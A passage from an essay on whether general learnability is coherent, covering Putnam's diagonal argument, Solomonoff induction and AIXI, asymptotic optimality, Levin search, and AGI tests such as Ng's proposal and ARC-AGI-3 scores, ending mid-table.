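The simplest version of learning from examples is predicting a sequence of bits, each 0 or 1. The learner predicts a bit, sees the right answer, and goes on to the next. Many other tasks also involve prediction. For example, an agent that learns from rewards has to predict which actions will bring them.

Shane Legg analysed such learners in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He counts a sequence as learned if, after some point, the learner predicts every bit correctly. The learner can make any finite number of mistakes first, and nobody needs to know when it has made the last one. The learnability definition has the same form, since it only requires some finite amount of practice to be enough.

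For each computable sequence there is a program that learns it, because a predictor can contain the program that generates the sequence. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no single program can learn them all.

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formal rule for measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. As Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam treated such a rule as a design for a "cleverest possible" learning machine. He argued that this machine should eventually detect every computable pattern and be computable itself, then showed that it could not meet both requirements.

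For any predictor that is a program and always gives an answer, we can write another program that runs the predictor at each step and outputs the opposite bit. The resulting sequence is computable because a program produces it, but the predictor gets every bit wrong. Mathematicians call this proof a diagonal argument.

Suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. The table shows the sequence that defeats it.

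| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and the predictor is wrong at every step. A child would soon see the pattern, so an obvious repair is a rule that predicts continued alternation whenever there are at least two bits and they have alternated so far. The improved predictor learns 1, 0, 1, 0, but the same construction now produces 1, 0, 0, 1 followed by 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. The new rule stops applying after the repeated 0, and the predictor goes back to following the majority and being wrong. Its designer could repair this fault too, but each repair creates a new program, and the construction produces another sequence that the new program always predicts wrongly.

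Guessing at random doesn't help. If the predictor gives probabilities, the other program can estimate them and choose the less likely bit each time. Legg notes that the predictor then does no better than tossing a coin.

Putnam's proof is a better reply to Hassabis than Goldfeder and colleagues' argument about finite brains, because the proof applies even to a program with unlimited resources. Hassabis claims that a general system could in theory learn anything computable. This is true if learning includes being given the right program, but false if the system is itself a program and must learn from examples alone.

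Aiming for a program that learns a sequence whenever any program can is no more modest than aiming for one that learns every computable sequence, because each computable sequence has some program that can learn it. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) compares the first goal with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of reasoning from past experience, which was that it succeeds wherever success is possible.

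### What a program can learn

In the 1960s, E. Mark Gold proved a related result about learners that must find a program that explains the data, as well as predict what comes next. The learner sees the values *f*(0), *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on of an unknown total computable function *f*, and guesses a program after each one. It identifies *f* in the limit if its guesses eventually settle on a single program that computes *f*. Gold showed that no computable learner can identify every total computable function in the limit.

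We can prove this by repeatedly making the learner change its guess. Suppose it has seen some values of a function and guessed a program that computes them. If all the remaining values were 0, it would eventually have to settle on a program that predicts zeros, and if they were all 1, on one that predicts ones. Its current guess can't do both, so a long enough run of zeros or a long enough run of ones must make it change that guess. Another program can search for such a run, add it to the data and repeat the search from there. This produces a total computable function on which the learner never settles.

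Learning is much easier if a program can produce a list of programs that all stop on every input, with at least one for each function that might have produced the data. The learner uses the first program on the list that fits all the data seen so far. New data eventually rule out any wrong program but never a correct one, so the learner reaches a correct program after a finite number of changes.

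For example, suppose the learner knows that the sequence is a block of bits repeated forever. It lists the possible blocks from shortest to longest, starting with 0, 1, 01 and 10. If the sequence is 100 repeated, the learner's first prediction is 0, from the block 0. This is wrong, so it moves on to the block 1 and predicts 1, which is also wrong. The block 10 fits the first two bits, so the learner predicts 1 for the third, which is wrong again. The first block that fits all three bits is 100, and the learner makes no more mistakes.

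Putnam recommended a similar method for science, in which scientists use the first proposed hypothesis that is consistent with the evidence. If somebody proposes the true hypothesis, and it is computable, scientists who follow the method will eventually accept and keep it. Putnam thought this gave his method an advantage over Carnap's formal rules, because the method depended on hypotheses that people had actually proposed. Sterkenburg replies that the two approaches have the same problem. Any fully specified version of Putnam's method needs a supply of hypotheses, and no computable supply can include all the computable ones without also including programs that never answer.

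If a program could list every total computable function as *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, we could define a new function *g*(*x*) = *fₓ*(*x*) + 1. This function would be total and computable, but it would differ from *f*₁ at 1, from *f*₂ at 2, and so on for every function on the list, so the list would be incomplete. A program can list all programs, including those that sometimes run forever, but a learner that tested each one against its data might wait forever for an answer.

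The restriction to listable functions is mild in practice, because they include every function that a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is known before they start. Those functions cover most calculations that people need.

Legg shows that a single, quite simple predictor can learn every sequence that a program can generate within a generous time limit. For all large enough *n*, the program must print the first *n* bits in fewer than 2*ⁿ* steps. After seeing *n* bits, the predictor runs every program up to *n* bits long for 2*ⁿ*⁺¹ steps. It then predicts the next bit using the first program, in a fixed order, that reproduces the sequence so far. The sequence that defeats this predictor still exists, but generating it requires running the predictor, which takes too long to stay within the limit.

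So a program can learn every sequence that anyone could generate quickly enough to use, but the method is far too slow to be practical. After 50 bits, the predictor may have to run over two million billion programs for over two million billion steps each. At a billion billion steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, predicting the next bit would then take about 160,000 years. Legg remarks that learning in the limit has become trivial at this point, and suggests also studying how quickly a predictor learns.

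### How complex a broad learner has to be

Legg's main result is that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of at least about *n* bits. Like Chollet, he measures complexity by the length of the shortest program. For a sequence, this is the shortest program that generates it, and for a predictor, it is the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

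This follows from the diagonal argument. The program that defeats a predictor consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse each answer. If the predictor is 1,000 bits long and the instruction adds 50, the sequence that defeats it has a complexity of at most 1,050 bits, so the predictor can't learn every sequence up to that complexity.

A simple predictor can still learn some extremely complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever, because every prediction after the random bits is correct. The difficulty is in learning every sequence up to a given complexity.

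Legg also shows that about *n* bits are enough. His predictor runs all programs up to *n* bits long and uses one that matches the data to make its prediction. The number of programs it has to wait for depends on how many of them keep printing forever. Watching the sequence would not reveal how many do, so somebody would have to build that number into the predictor.

Turing hoped that a child machine could start with a short program and learn everything else from its teachers. No short program can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, however well it is taught. But Legg's time-limited predictor is short and can learn any sequence that is practical to generate, so these results don't rule out Turing's hope, although a useful child machine would have to learn far faster than this predictor.

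Mathematicians may also be unable to prove that a broad learner works. Legg shows that any consistent formal system able to express such claims has a complexity limit. For any level of complexity above that limit, many predictors can learn every sequence up to that level, but nobody can use the system to prove that a particular predictor does. He estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable formal systems, and concludes that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

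### The "no free lunch" theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem against definitions that cover everything computable. Under this theorem, all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen cases when their results are averaged over every possible function, with each function given equal weight.

Suppose all 16 sequences of four bits are equally likely, and a learner has seen 1, 0, 1. The full sequence must be 1, 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1, 1, so either prediction for the last bit is right half the time, even though the first three bits alternate. The same is true after any other three bits and for longer sequences, so no learner can do better than chance on average.

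The usual reply is that real tasks are not a random sample of all functions. Most functions have no pattern to learn. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of 100 bits can be generated by a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence, because there aren't enough short programs. Tax codes, languages and diseases are much more regular than most functions. If every function were equally likely, experience would not help us predict new cases, and people couldn't learn either.

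The theorem also concerns cases that the learner hasn't seen. If a task has only a finite number of possible inputs, a learner with enough memory can practise on all of them and remember the answers. It would eventually perform perfectly even if the answers had no pattern. The theorem therefore limits how well a learner can generalise from limited experience. The learnability definition doesn't measure this ability unless new cases keep appearing.

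We also can't simply apply the average to all computable sequences, because no probability distribution can give each of them the same chance. There are infinitely many of them, but no more than there are whole numbers, so their chances must add up to one. The total would be zero if each chance were zero, and infinite if each were the same positive number. Some sequences must therefore count for more than others. Sterkenburg notes that precise versions of the theorem depend on the learning problem and on what counts as success, and that free lunches are possible if these requirements are weak enough.

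As Goldfeder and colleagues stress, the theorem means that a learner needs assumptions that suit its tasks. But this doesn't show that different human jobs need different algorithms. Accountants and surgeons work in the same world, and an assumption such as "similar causes usually have similar effects" may help with both jobs. We need experiments to find out how far one set of assumptions can serve all human tasks, because the theorem can't settle that question.

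Their argument about the amount of computation required is more persuasive. Even standard planning problems can quickly become intractable in the worst case, and problems that involve uncertainty are similarly difficult. A specialised program can avoid some of the hardest cases by considering fewer situations and goals. These are good reasons to expect a broad learner to need a lot of computation, but they don't show that one is impossible. The diagonal argument is better for showing impossibility because it gives, for any program, a computable sequence that the program can't learn, and it doesn't depend on how likely that sequence is.

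### Do human-learnable tasks rescue the definition?

The original learnability definition is much less ambitious, because it covers only tasks that humans can learn. If a program can simulate a human brain, it can learn whatever that brain can. For example, a program that simulated a surgeon's brain from birth, with equivalent eyes, hands and teachers, would learn surgery as the surgeon did. The simulation doesn't have to copy every atom, as long as any differences don't affect what the brain learns. Random numbers can replace any genuine randomness in the brain.

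Simulating one brain is not enough, however, because no single person can learn every task that some human can. A program could instead simulate many people, let each learn the task, and follow whoever has done best so far. If the task is to predict bits, and one of the simulated people eventually stops making mistakes, the program will too. Anyone who keeps making mistakes will eventually have a worse record than that person, so the program will stop using their predictions.

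A result in Sterkenburg shows that the program could lose little by not knowing in advance whom to trust. Suppose each simulated person gives probabilities for the next bit, and the program averages them, giving more weight to people who have predicted well. The penalty for a prediction is −log₂ of the probability given to the bit that appears, so a probability of 1/2 adds one point and a probability of 1/4 adds two. If a person starts with weight *w*, the program's total penalty exceeds that person's by at most −log₂ *w*, however long the sequence. With eight billion people and equal starting weights, the program's total would exceed the best person's by at most 33 points.

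In surgery, the simulated people couldn't all operate on the same patient, since each decision changes what happens next. They would need separate practice, and someone would have to compare their results. But the learnability definition sets no limit on practice, so this doesn't prevent the program from meeting it. The program could also save a copy of each person at their best, so old age didn't reduce its performance.

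The argument assumes that brains are computable. Some philosophers have argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human minds can do things no machine can, but this is disputed. If they were right, humans might be able to learn some tasks that no program can, in which case no ordinary computer could meet the definition. But even if some process in the brain is uncomputable, a program might learn a task such as surgery in another way, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings.

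If brains are computable, a program that simulates billions of people would satisfy the definition once it is restricted to tasks humans can learn. The restricted definition is therefore coherent, which answers the objection that it requires something mathematically impossible. This is a weak conclusion, because such a program would need an enormous amount of computation and nobody knows how to build one. It also doesn't show whether today's methods could produce a more practical learner.

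Putnam assumed that human methods would eventually detect every computable pattern. One of his examples was a law that all the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red, which he said scientists' existing methods could establish. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, so a formal rule needn't be able to detect it. Putnam was probably right about the primes, which a patient observer could recognise. But if brains are computable, his own proof shows that human methods wouldn't detect every computable pattern. A program could simulate a scientist, work out each prediction, and always produce the opposite, so the scientist would never learn the sequence. Other people might, but another program could produce the opposite of the combined predictions of everyone alive. A machine that failed to learn that sequence could still meet the learnability definition.

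## Does an ideal agent with unlimited computation meet the definition?

For every program that learns from examples, there is a computable sequence it never learns. The diagonal argument that proves this applies only to programs. Theorists have also described learners that rely on calculations no computer can finish. Nobody can build these learners, but we can still ask whether they would learn every computable task.

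### Predicting with every program at once

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction, that uses every possible program. A program that is *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−*L*), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. This is about one in a thousand for a 10-bit program and one in a million for a 20-bit program. As the sequence arrives, the predictor drops every program that has printed a wrong bit. It then predicts the next bit by combining the predictions of the remaining programs in proportion to their weights.

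Suppose there were only two programs. One is 3 bits long and prints 1 forever, and the other is 5 bits long and prints 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the shorter program counts four times as much. Both print 1 first. For the second bit, the predictor gives a probability of 4/5 to 1 and 1/5 to 0. If the bit is 0, the predictor rules out the shorter program and makes no more mistakes on the alternating sequence.

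The earlier result about averaging simulated people also limits the errors here. Under the same penalty system, a program of *L* bits has a starting weight of 2^(−*L*), so the predictor's total penalty exceeds the program's by at most *L* points. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the predictor's total penalty is at most 1,000 points, however long the sequence. Favouring the wrong bit adds at least one point, so the predictor can do so at most 1,000 times.

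The shortest program that generates the sequence gives the lowest limit, and the length of that program is the sequence's complexity. This length depends on the programming language or, more formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. A program for one machine can run on another if it starts with a translator. If the translator is 300 bits long, the limit rises from 1,000 errors to 1,300.

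Solomonoff induction therefore learns every computable sequence, so the ambitious version of the learnability definition is coherent for prediction. Putnam's proof does not apply to Solomonoff induction because no program can calculate its predictions. Suppose a program has printed every bit correctly so far but has not yet printed the next one. It might do so after another billion steps, or never. The exact vote depends on whether it does, and no program can always determine that. If we ran all the programs for longer and longer, our estimates would approach the exact vote, but we could never tell how close they were.

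### From predicting to acting

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this method to an agent called AIXI, which acts as well as predicts. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In bookkeeping, the observation might be a page of the ledger and the reward a mark for the last entry. Each program now represents an environment AIXI might be in and determines which observation and reward follow each action.

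AIXI gives more weight to environments with shorter programs and drops those that don't match its experience. It then calculates the weighted average reward each plan would earn across the remaining environments, and takes the first action of the best plan. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward counts nine-tenths as much if it arrives one step later.

AIXI is even harder to compute than Solomonoff induction. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no program can make successive guesses that always settle on AIXI's choices. A program can do this for an agent that may choose any plan within a small margin of the best, partly because the program no longer has to tell apart plans that are almost equally good.

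### A score that counts from the first step

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same weights in 2007 to define universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = the sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the environment μ, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there from the first step onward, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI has the highest possible score because it chooses its actions to maximise this weighted sum.

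Legg and Hutter's score depends on how quickly an agent learns, because it includes the reward earned along the way. Suppose an environment gives no reward until the agent has worked out the task, then gives the maximum reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that needs 10 steps earns 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. One that needs 1,000 steps earns about 0.00004. The two agents count the same under the learnability definition. But the score measures speed only in steps, so an agent could calculate for a million years between steps without lowering its score.

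An agent can also get an excellent score without being able to learn for long. Leike and Hutter describe a table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation during its first *k* steps. The table would be impossibly large, but in principle an agent could follow it and then repeat a single action forever. If *k* is 1,000 and the discount factor is 0.99, the agent's score is at most about 0.00004 below AIXI's, because later steps hardly affect the score. Those steps do matter under the learnability definition, since an agent that stops responding to experience after 1,000 steps could never learn a task that takes longer.

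### Why AIXI may stop exploring

AIXI does not learn to act as well as possible in every computable environment. Hutter had conjectured that it would do so on average in the long run, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. In the abstract of a later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau attributes the difficulties to the agent being active. Unlike someone predicting a sequence, who sees the right answer whatever they predict, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

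Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate the problem with a simplified version of AIXI. We can picture their example as a choice between two levers. The steady lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The late lever gives nothing until some unknown step, then gives a reward of 1 every time. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the late lever never giving a reward and 1/4 to it giving rewards from the start, and it divides the remaining 1/4 among later steps. Its discount factor is 0.9.

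Trying the late lever once at the start is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. This is more than the 0.5 from the steady lever, so the agent explores. But if it tries the late lever at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the lever will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try would then be worth at most 1/103 + 102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.46. Pulling the steady lever provides no new evidence about the late one, so the agent never tries the late lever again. If the late lever starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent will from then on get half the reward it could have.

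Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring when the risk is no longer worth it. The agent still learns well from what it sees. If a teacher pulled the late lever at step 200 and showed it the result, it would switch at once. Whether such an agent meets the learnability definition therefore depends on who chooses what it practices. It may fail if left alone but succeed with a teacher who makes it try things, as teachers often do with people.

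Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, note that agents that average over environments in this way can miss the best behaviour even when the list of possible environments is finite and each has some weight. They propose an optimistic agent, which acts as if it were in the most favourable environment that still fits the evidence. With a finite list, this agent eventually acts optimally at every step.

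### Empty threats and the choice of machine

An unlucky choice of universal machine adds only a limited number of errors to Solomonoff induction, but it can be disastrous for AIXI. Leike and Hutter show how to choose a machine that makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however bad. On this machine, a very short program describes an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The true environment has no such penalty, but AIXI never departs from the policy, so it never learns this.

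In one version of their construction, AIXI gives this threat a probability of 99%. Any deviation from the policy therefore has an expected value below 0.01, so AIXI follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from it, even if another policy would earn 1. Leike and Hutter apply this to predicting bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would earn 1/2.

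Universal intelligence also depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter prove that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum under a suitable machine. They also prove that an AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum under another.

Requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one would not rule out every unnatural machine. With the figures above, the bad machine needs only seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. Somebody would also have to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

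The learnability definition avoids part of this problem because it requires a system to learn every accessible task instead of adding up scores, so nobody has to decide how much each task counts. The system still needs initial assumptions, and bad ones could stop it from exploring. A teacher can help here too, since rewarding a single departure from the policy would disprove the threat.

### What an agent can achieve in the long run

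If AIXI can fail, perhaps another agent would learn to do as well as possible in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, make this question precise by comparing an agent's expected future reward with the most that any agent could expect from the same situation. The difference is the agent's gap. Researchers have since studied three main standards:

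- Strong optimality requires the gap to shrink to zero.
- Weak optimality requires the gap to shrink to zero when averaged over the agent's life so far.
- Optimality in mean requires the average gap to shrink to zero across all the ways the agent's life might go.

Strong optimality is close to the learnability definition, with the best possible performance in place of a human's. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent can achieve it in every computable environment. The example of the two levers shows why. If the late lever never gives a reward, the agent loses some reward with each pull, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop pulling it. Now suppose the lever starts giving the better reward just after the agent's last pull. The agent has seen the same things as it would if the lever never gave a reward, so it behaves the same way and never discovers the change.

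Weak optimality is easier to achieve because the agent can keep exploring as long as it does so more and more rarely. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that usually acts on the first environment in a list that fits its experience, but sometimes explores at random for increasingly long periods. It is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment if it discounts the future at a constant rate. They also give a discount rule under which no agent is weakly optimal. Under this rule, the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, so it has to explore for periods about as long as its life so far, which takes up too much of its life for it to be weakly optimal.

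An agent that makes some choices at random can do better. Suppose it pulls the late lever at step *t* with probability 1/*t*. The expected loss per step shrinks to zero, but the agent never stops trying the lever. If the lever starts giving rewards after step 1,000, the chance that the agent hasn't found out by step 100,000 is 1%.

This simple rule can miss things that are visible only at increasingly rare moments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) therefore proposes an agent called Inq, which explores more often when it expects to learn more about its environment. Inq also considers series of exploratory actions, because some discoveries take several steps. Because there is only a limited amount to learn, Inq gradually explores less and relies more on what it has learned. Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly optimal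 in every computable environment, including those that involve chance, as long as it does not look further and further ahead over time.

Thompson sampling is a simpler method. The agent picks an environment at random, using the probability it currently assigns to each, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, then picks again. In the lever example, nothing the agent sees can rule out the true environment, so it will eventually pick that environment and pull the late lever. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that this method is optimal in mean. It isn't strongly optimal, because in some environments the agent has to keep testing mistaken ideas, and the reward it loses by doing so never shrinks.

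Leike and colleagues give no rate at which the agent improves, and they think it is probably impossible to give one for such a broad range of environments. Their guarantee therefore doesn't account for learning speed, and neither does the learnability definition.

### Mistakes that end the practice

Suppose an agent faces two doors in each of two environments. In the first environment, the left door leads to a lifetime of maximum reward and the right door leads to a pit from which nobody can escape. In the second, the doors are swapped. An agent that must choose without clues will fall into the pit in at least one of these environments. It will then know which door was right, but it can never use that knowledge.

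The standards above don't count this as a failure because they compare the agent with the best that any agent could do from the same situation. No agent in the pit can do better, so an agent there counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues also compare Thompson sampling with an agent that knew the environment from the start. They show that the average reward lost per step shrinks to zero, but only in environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes.

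The learnability definition handles the room better, because someone who can open only one door, once, gets no practice, so the task isn't accessible. The definition applies to the room only if the agent gets more attempts, a simulator or a teacher who knows the answer. AlphaZero could learn from the chess games it lost because it could always play another. Most theories of reinforcement learning similarly assume that an agent can return to any situation it has left. But Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that people in the real world can't revisit their past.

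An agent that tries to learn everything puts itself in danger. Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that if the true environment offers no way to stay close to the maximum reward forever, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means that the agent no longer has any real chance of causing its own destruction, which for an advanced agent would mean losing many of its abilities.

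The proof depends on the agent having to keep retrying every action. Suppose it has jumped off a wall 100 times and gained nothing. There is a computable environment that matches its experience so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the 101st jump. An agent that must succeed in every computable environment can't ignore this possibility, so it has to jump again at some point. The same argument then applies to every later jump. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is less than 1%.

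One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. People leave many such questions unanswered, so the human standard doesn't require a machine to answer them either. The conflict between learning and survival is therefore mainly a problem for the version of the definition that covers every computable task.

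Cohen and colleagues propose a more careful agent, Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act for it. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more, but the probability that it does so eventually falls to zero. They prove that in the long run Mentee will perform at least as well as the mentor. The proof requires that Mentee look only a limited distance ahead and that its initial assumptions allow for the true environment and the mentor's true behaviour. In a simple simulated world with irreversible mistakes, Mentee outperformed both a weak mentor and existing agents designed to be optimal in the long run.

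Mentee's guarantee is closer to the learnability definition than strong optimality is. If its mentor is a trained surgeon, Mentee will eventually operate at least as well as that surgeon, without experimenting on patients on its own. But the mentor must be safe as well as skilled, and Mentee is an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly.

### What the ideal costs to run

Solomonoff induction and AIXI have unlimited computation, so they can consider every program. A real computer has to spend time on each one. Leonid Levin's search method, from the early 1970s, shows how long this can take. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check, and gives each program a share of the running time equal to 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the program's length in bits. If a program of length *L* finds the answer in *T* steps, the search takes about 2ᴸ × *T* steps.

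The table shows how long this takes at a supercomputer's 10¹⁸ steps a second, even if the right program needs only a single step.

| Length of the right program | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 10¹⁵ | 0.001 seconds |
| 70 bits | 10²¹ | 20 minutes |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 150 bits | 10⁴⁵ | 45 billion billion years |

A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, and a useful bookkeeping program would be far longer. In theory, Levin's search is still almost as good as the best program for any problem, because the factor 2ᴸ does not grow with the size of the problem. The factor also makes no difference under the learnability definition, which sets no limit on computation.

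Hutter also designed a computable version of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps. Each action therefore takes about *t* × 2ˡ steps. AIXI*tl* is also vulnerable to bad initial assumptions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a set of weights that prevents it from taking any action.

A learner can avoid most of this computation if it already knows something useful. If a library of routines let it write the 100-bit program in 50 bits, Levin's search would take a thousandth of a second instead of 40,000 years. Chollet counts such knowledge against a system, but someone who wants to build a practical learner has good reason to include it.

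A learner can also cover fewer environments. Lattimore and Hutter note that a program with a source of random numbers could run their exploring agent if another program could list all possible environments. They also doubt that environments designed to defeat a particular agent matter much in practice, because the world doesn't generally seem adversarial. But if the environment contains another learner, such as a business rival, each may have to become more complex to keep up with the other.

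### One objective for everything

AIXI is also a partial answer to Drexler's doubt that one objective could cover every subject. Its objective is to maximise whatever reward it receives, and the reward can come from a chemist in one environment and a Greek teacher in another, so nobody has to write a formula that combines organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis. This objective is coherent, even though AIXI is impossible to build.

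But Drexler's doubt is harder to answer for a system with limited resources. If learning more Greek leaves less time for chemistry, someone has to decide how much each subject is worth. Legg and Hutter decide this by giving more weight to environments with shorter programs, but a short program doesn't make a task valuable, and the weights depend on which universal machine is chosen.

The learnability definition sets a separate standard for each task, so it doesn't require a single objective. A system could meet every standard by learning one task at a time. Drexler's question about rewards then has a different answer for each task. For Greek, someone who reads the language can mark the translations.

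## How could the definition be tested, and how do current systems do?

No test can confirm that a system meets the learnability definition, because the definition covers every accessible task and testers can only try some of them. A single failure would normally refute a claim about every task, but the definition alone doesn't limit how much practice a system gets. If a system can't learn to keep accounts from a million examples, its makers can reply that it needs ten million.

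Testers can sometimes rule a system out by examining its design. For example, a chess program that chooses its moves from a fixed table will never improve. But most modern AI systems are too complicated for anyone to predict their learning curves this way, so a failure counts against them only if the testers have set a limit on practice beforehand.

With a limit, testers can also estimate what share of tasks a system can learn. Suppose they draw tasks at random from a very long list, and the system learns every one within the limit. If it could learn only 95% of the list, it would pass 59 tasks in a row less than 5% of the time, so 59 straight passes are good evidence that it can learn more than 95%. Equally strong evidence that it can learn more than 99% requires 299 straight passes, and for 99.9% it requires 2,995.

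A short test is easy to pass by luck. If testers picked ten of the imaginary economy's 100 occupations at random, the frozen expert, which can do only 95 of them, would pass all ten about 58% of the time.

### A test that begins with training

The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a test that includes a period of learning. In his "Turing-AGI Test", a judge designs several days of work for either a computer or a skilled professional. Either one uses an ordinary computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. The judge might train the test-taker as a call-centre operator and then have them take calls, with feedback throughout. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

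Ng defines AGI by performance, as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but his test fills several gaps in the learnability definition. It specifies the equipment, so a system's makers can't excuse a failure by saying the task was inaccessible. It limits training to a few days, so a system that needs 32 years of practice fails. It also ends with real work, so a system can't pass just by having the potential to learn.

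The judge keeps the task secret until the test begins. Ng thinks this matters because AI developers end up tuning their systems, at least indirectly, to published tests. He also wants judges to assess the work instead of trying to spot the machine. In the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the original Turing test, programs had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

A system that already knew how to run a call centre could pass without learning anything. The judge could check for this by testing the system before and after training, or by asking it to support an invented product. A few days is too short to train a surgeon, so the test covers only jobs that a skilled person can pick up quickly. Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a system must pass, and success at one would be very weak evidence that it could learn the others.

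### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning with strictly limited practice. It was created by the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which adds a condition on learning speed to the learnability definition.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 simple computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

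The designers tried to make sure that prior knowledge wouldn't help much either. Following Chollet's earlier advice to testers, they tried to make the games rely only on innate knowledge, so the games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go". They also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

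Only 25 of the games are public. They contain 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026). The foundation uses another 55 games, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The public games are easier than the private ones, so public and private scores aren't comparable.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. When the foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. The human standard for a level is roughly the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. A typical person who tried every game would probably score less than 100%.

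A system's score on a level is the ratio of the human number of actions to its own, squared. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human standard gets 25% of the credit, which *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes as a penalty on unguided exploration. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that matches the human standard on the first four levels but takes twice as many actions on the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25)/15, or 75%.

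To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. An agent that finished at that point would earn only 4% for the level, so the limit hardly changes the scores. But a slow learner that would eventually have finished gets the same zero as an agent that never would have, even though only the slow learner passes under the bare learnability definition.

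### From half a percent to nearly everything

The best model scored 0.37% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The benchmark then compared models with the second-best of ten human testers. After the foundation revised its scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the models tested at launch, with 0.50%.

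Scores rose quickly over the summer. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software that connects a model to a task and determines how much the model keeps from earlier turns.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both arrangements. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense older parts of a long conversation (compaction).

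The table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games. The reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
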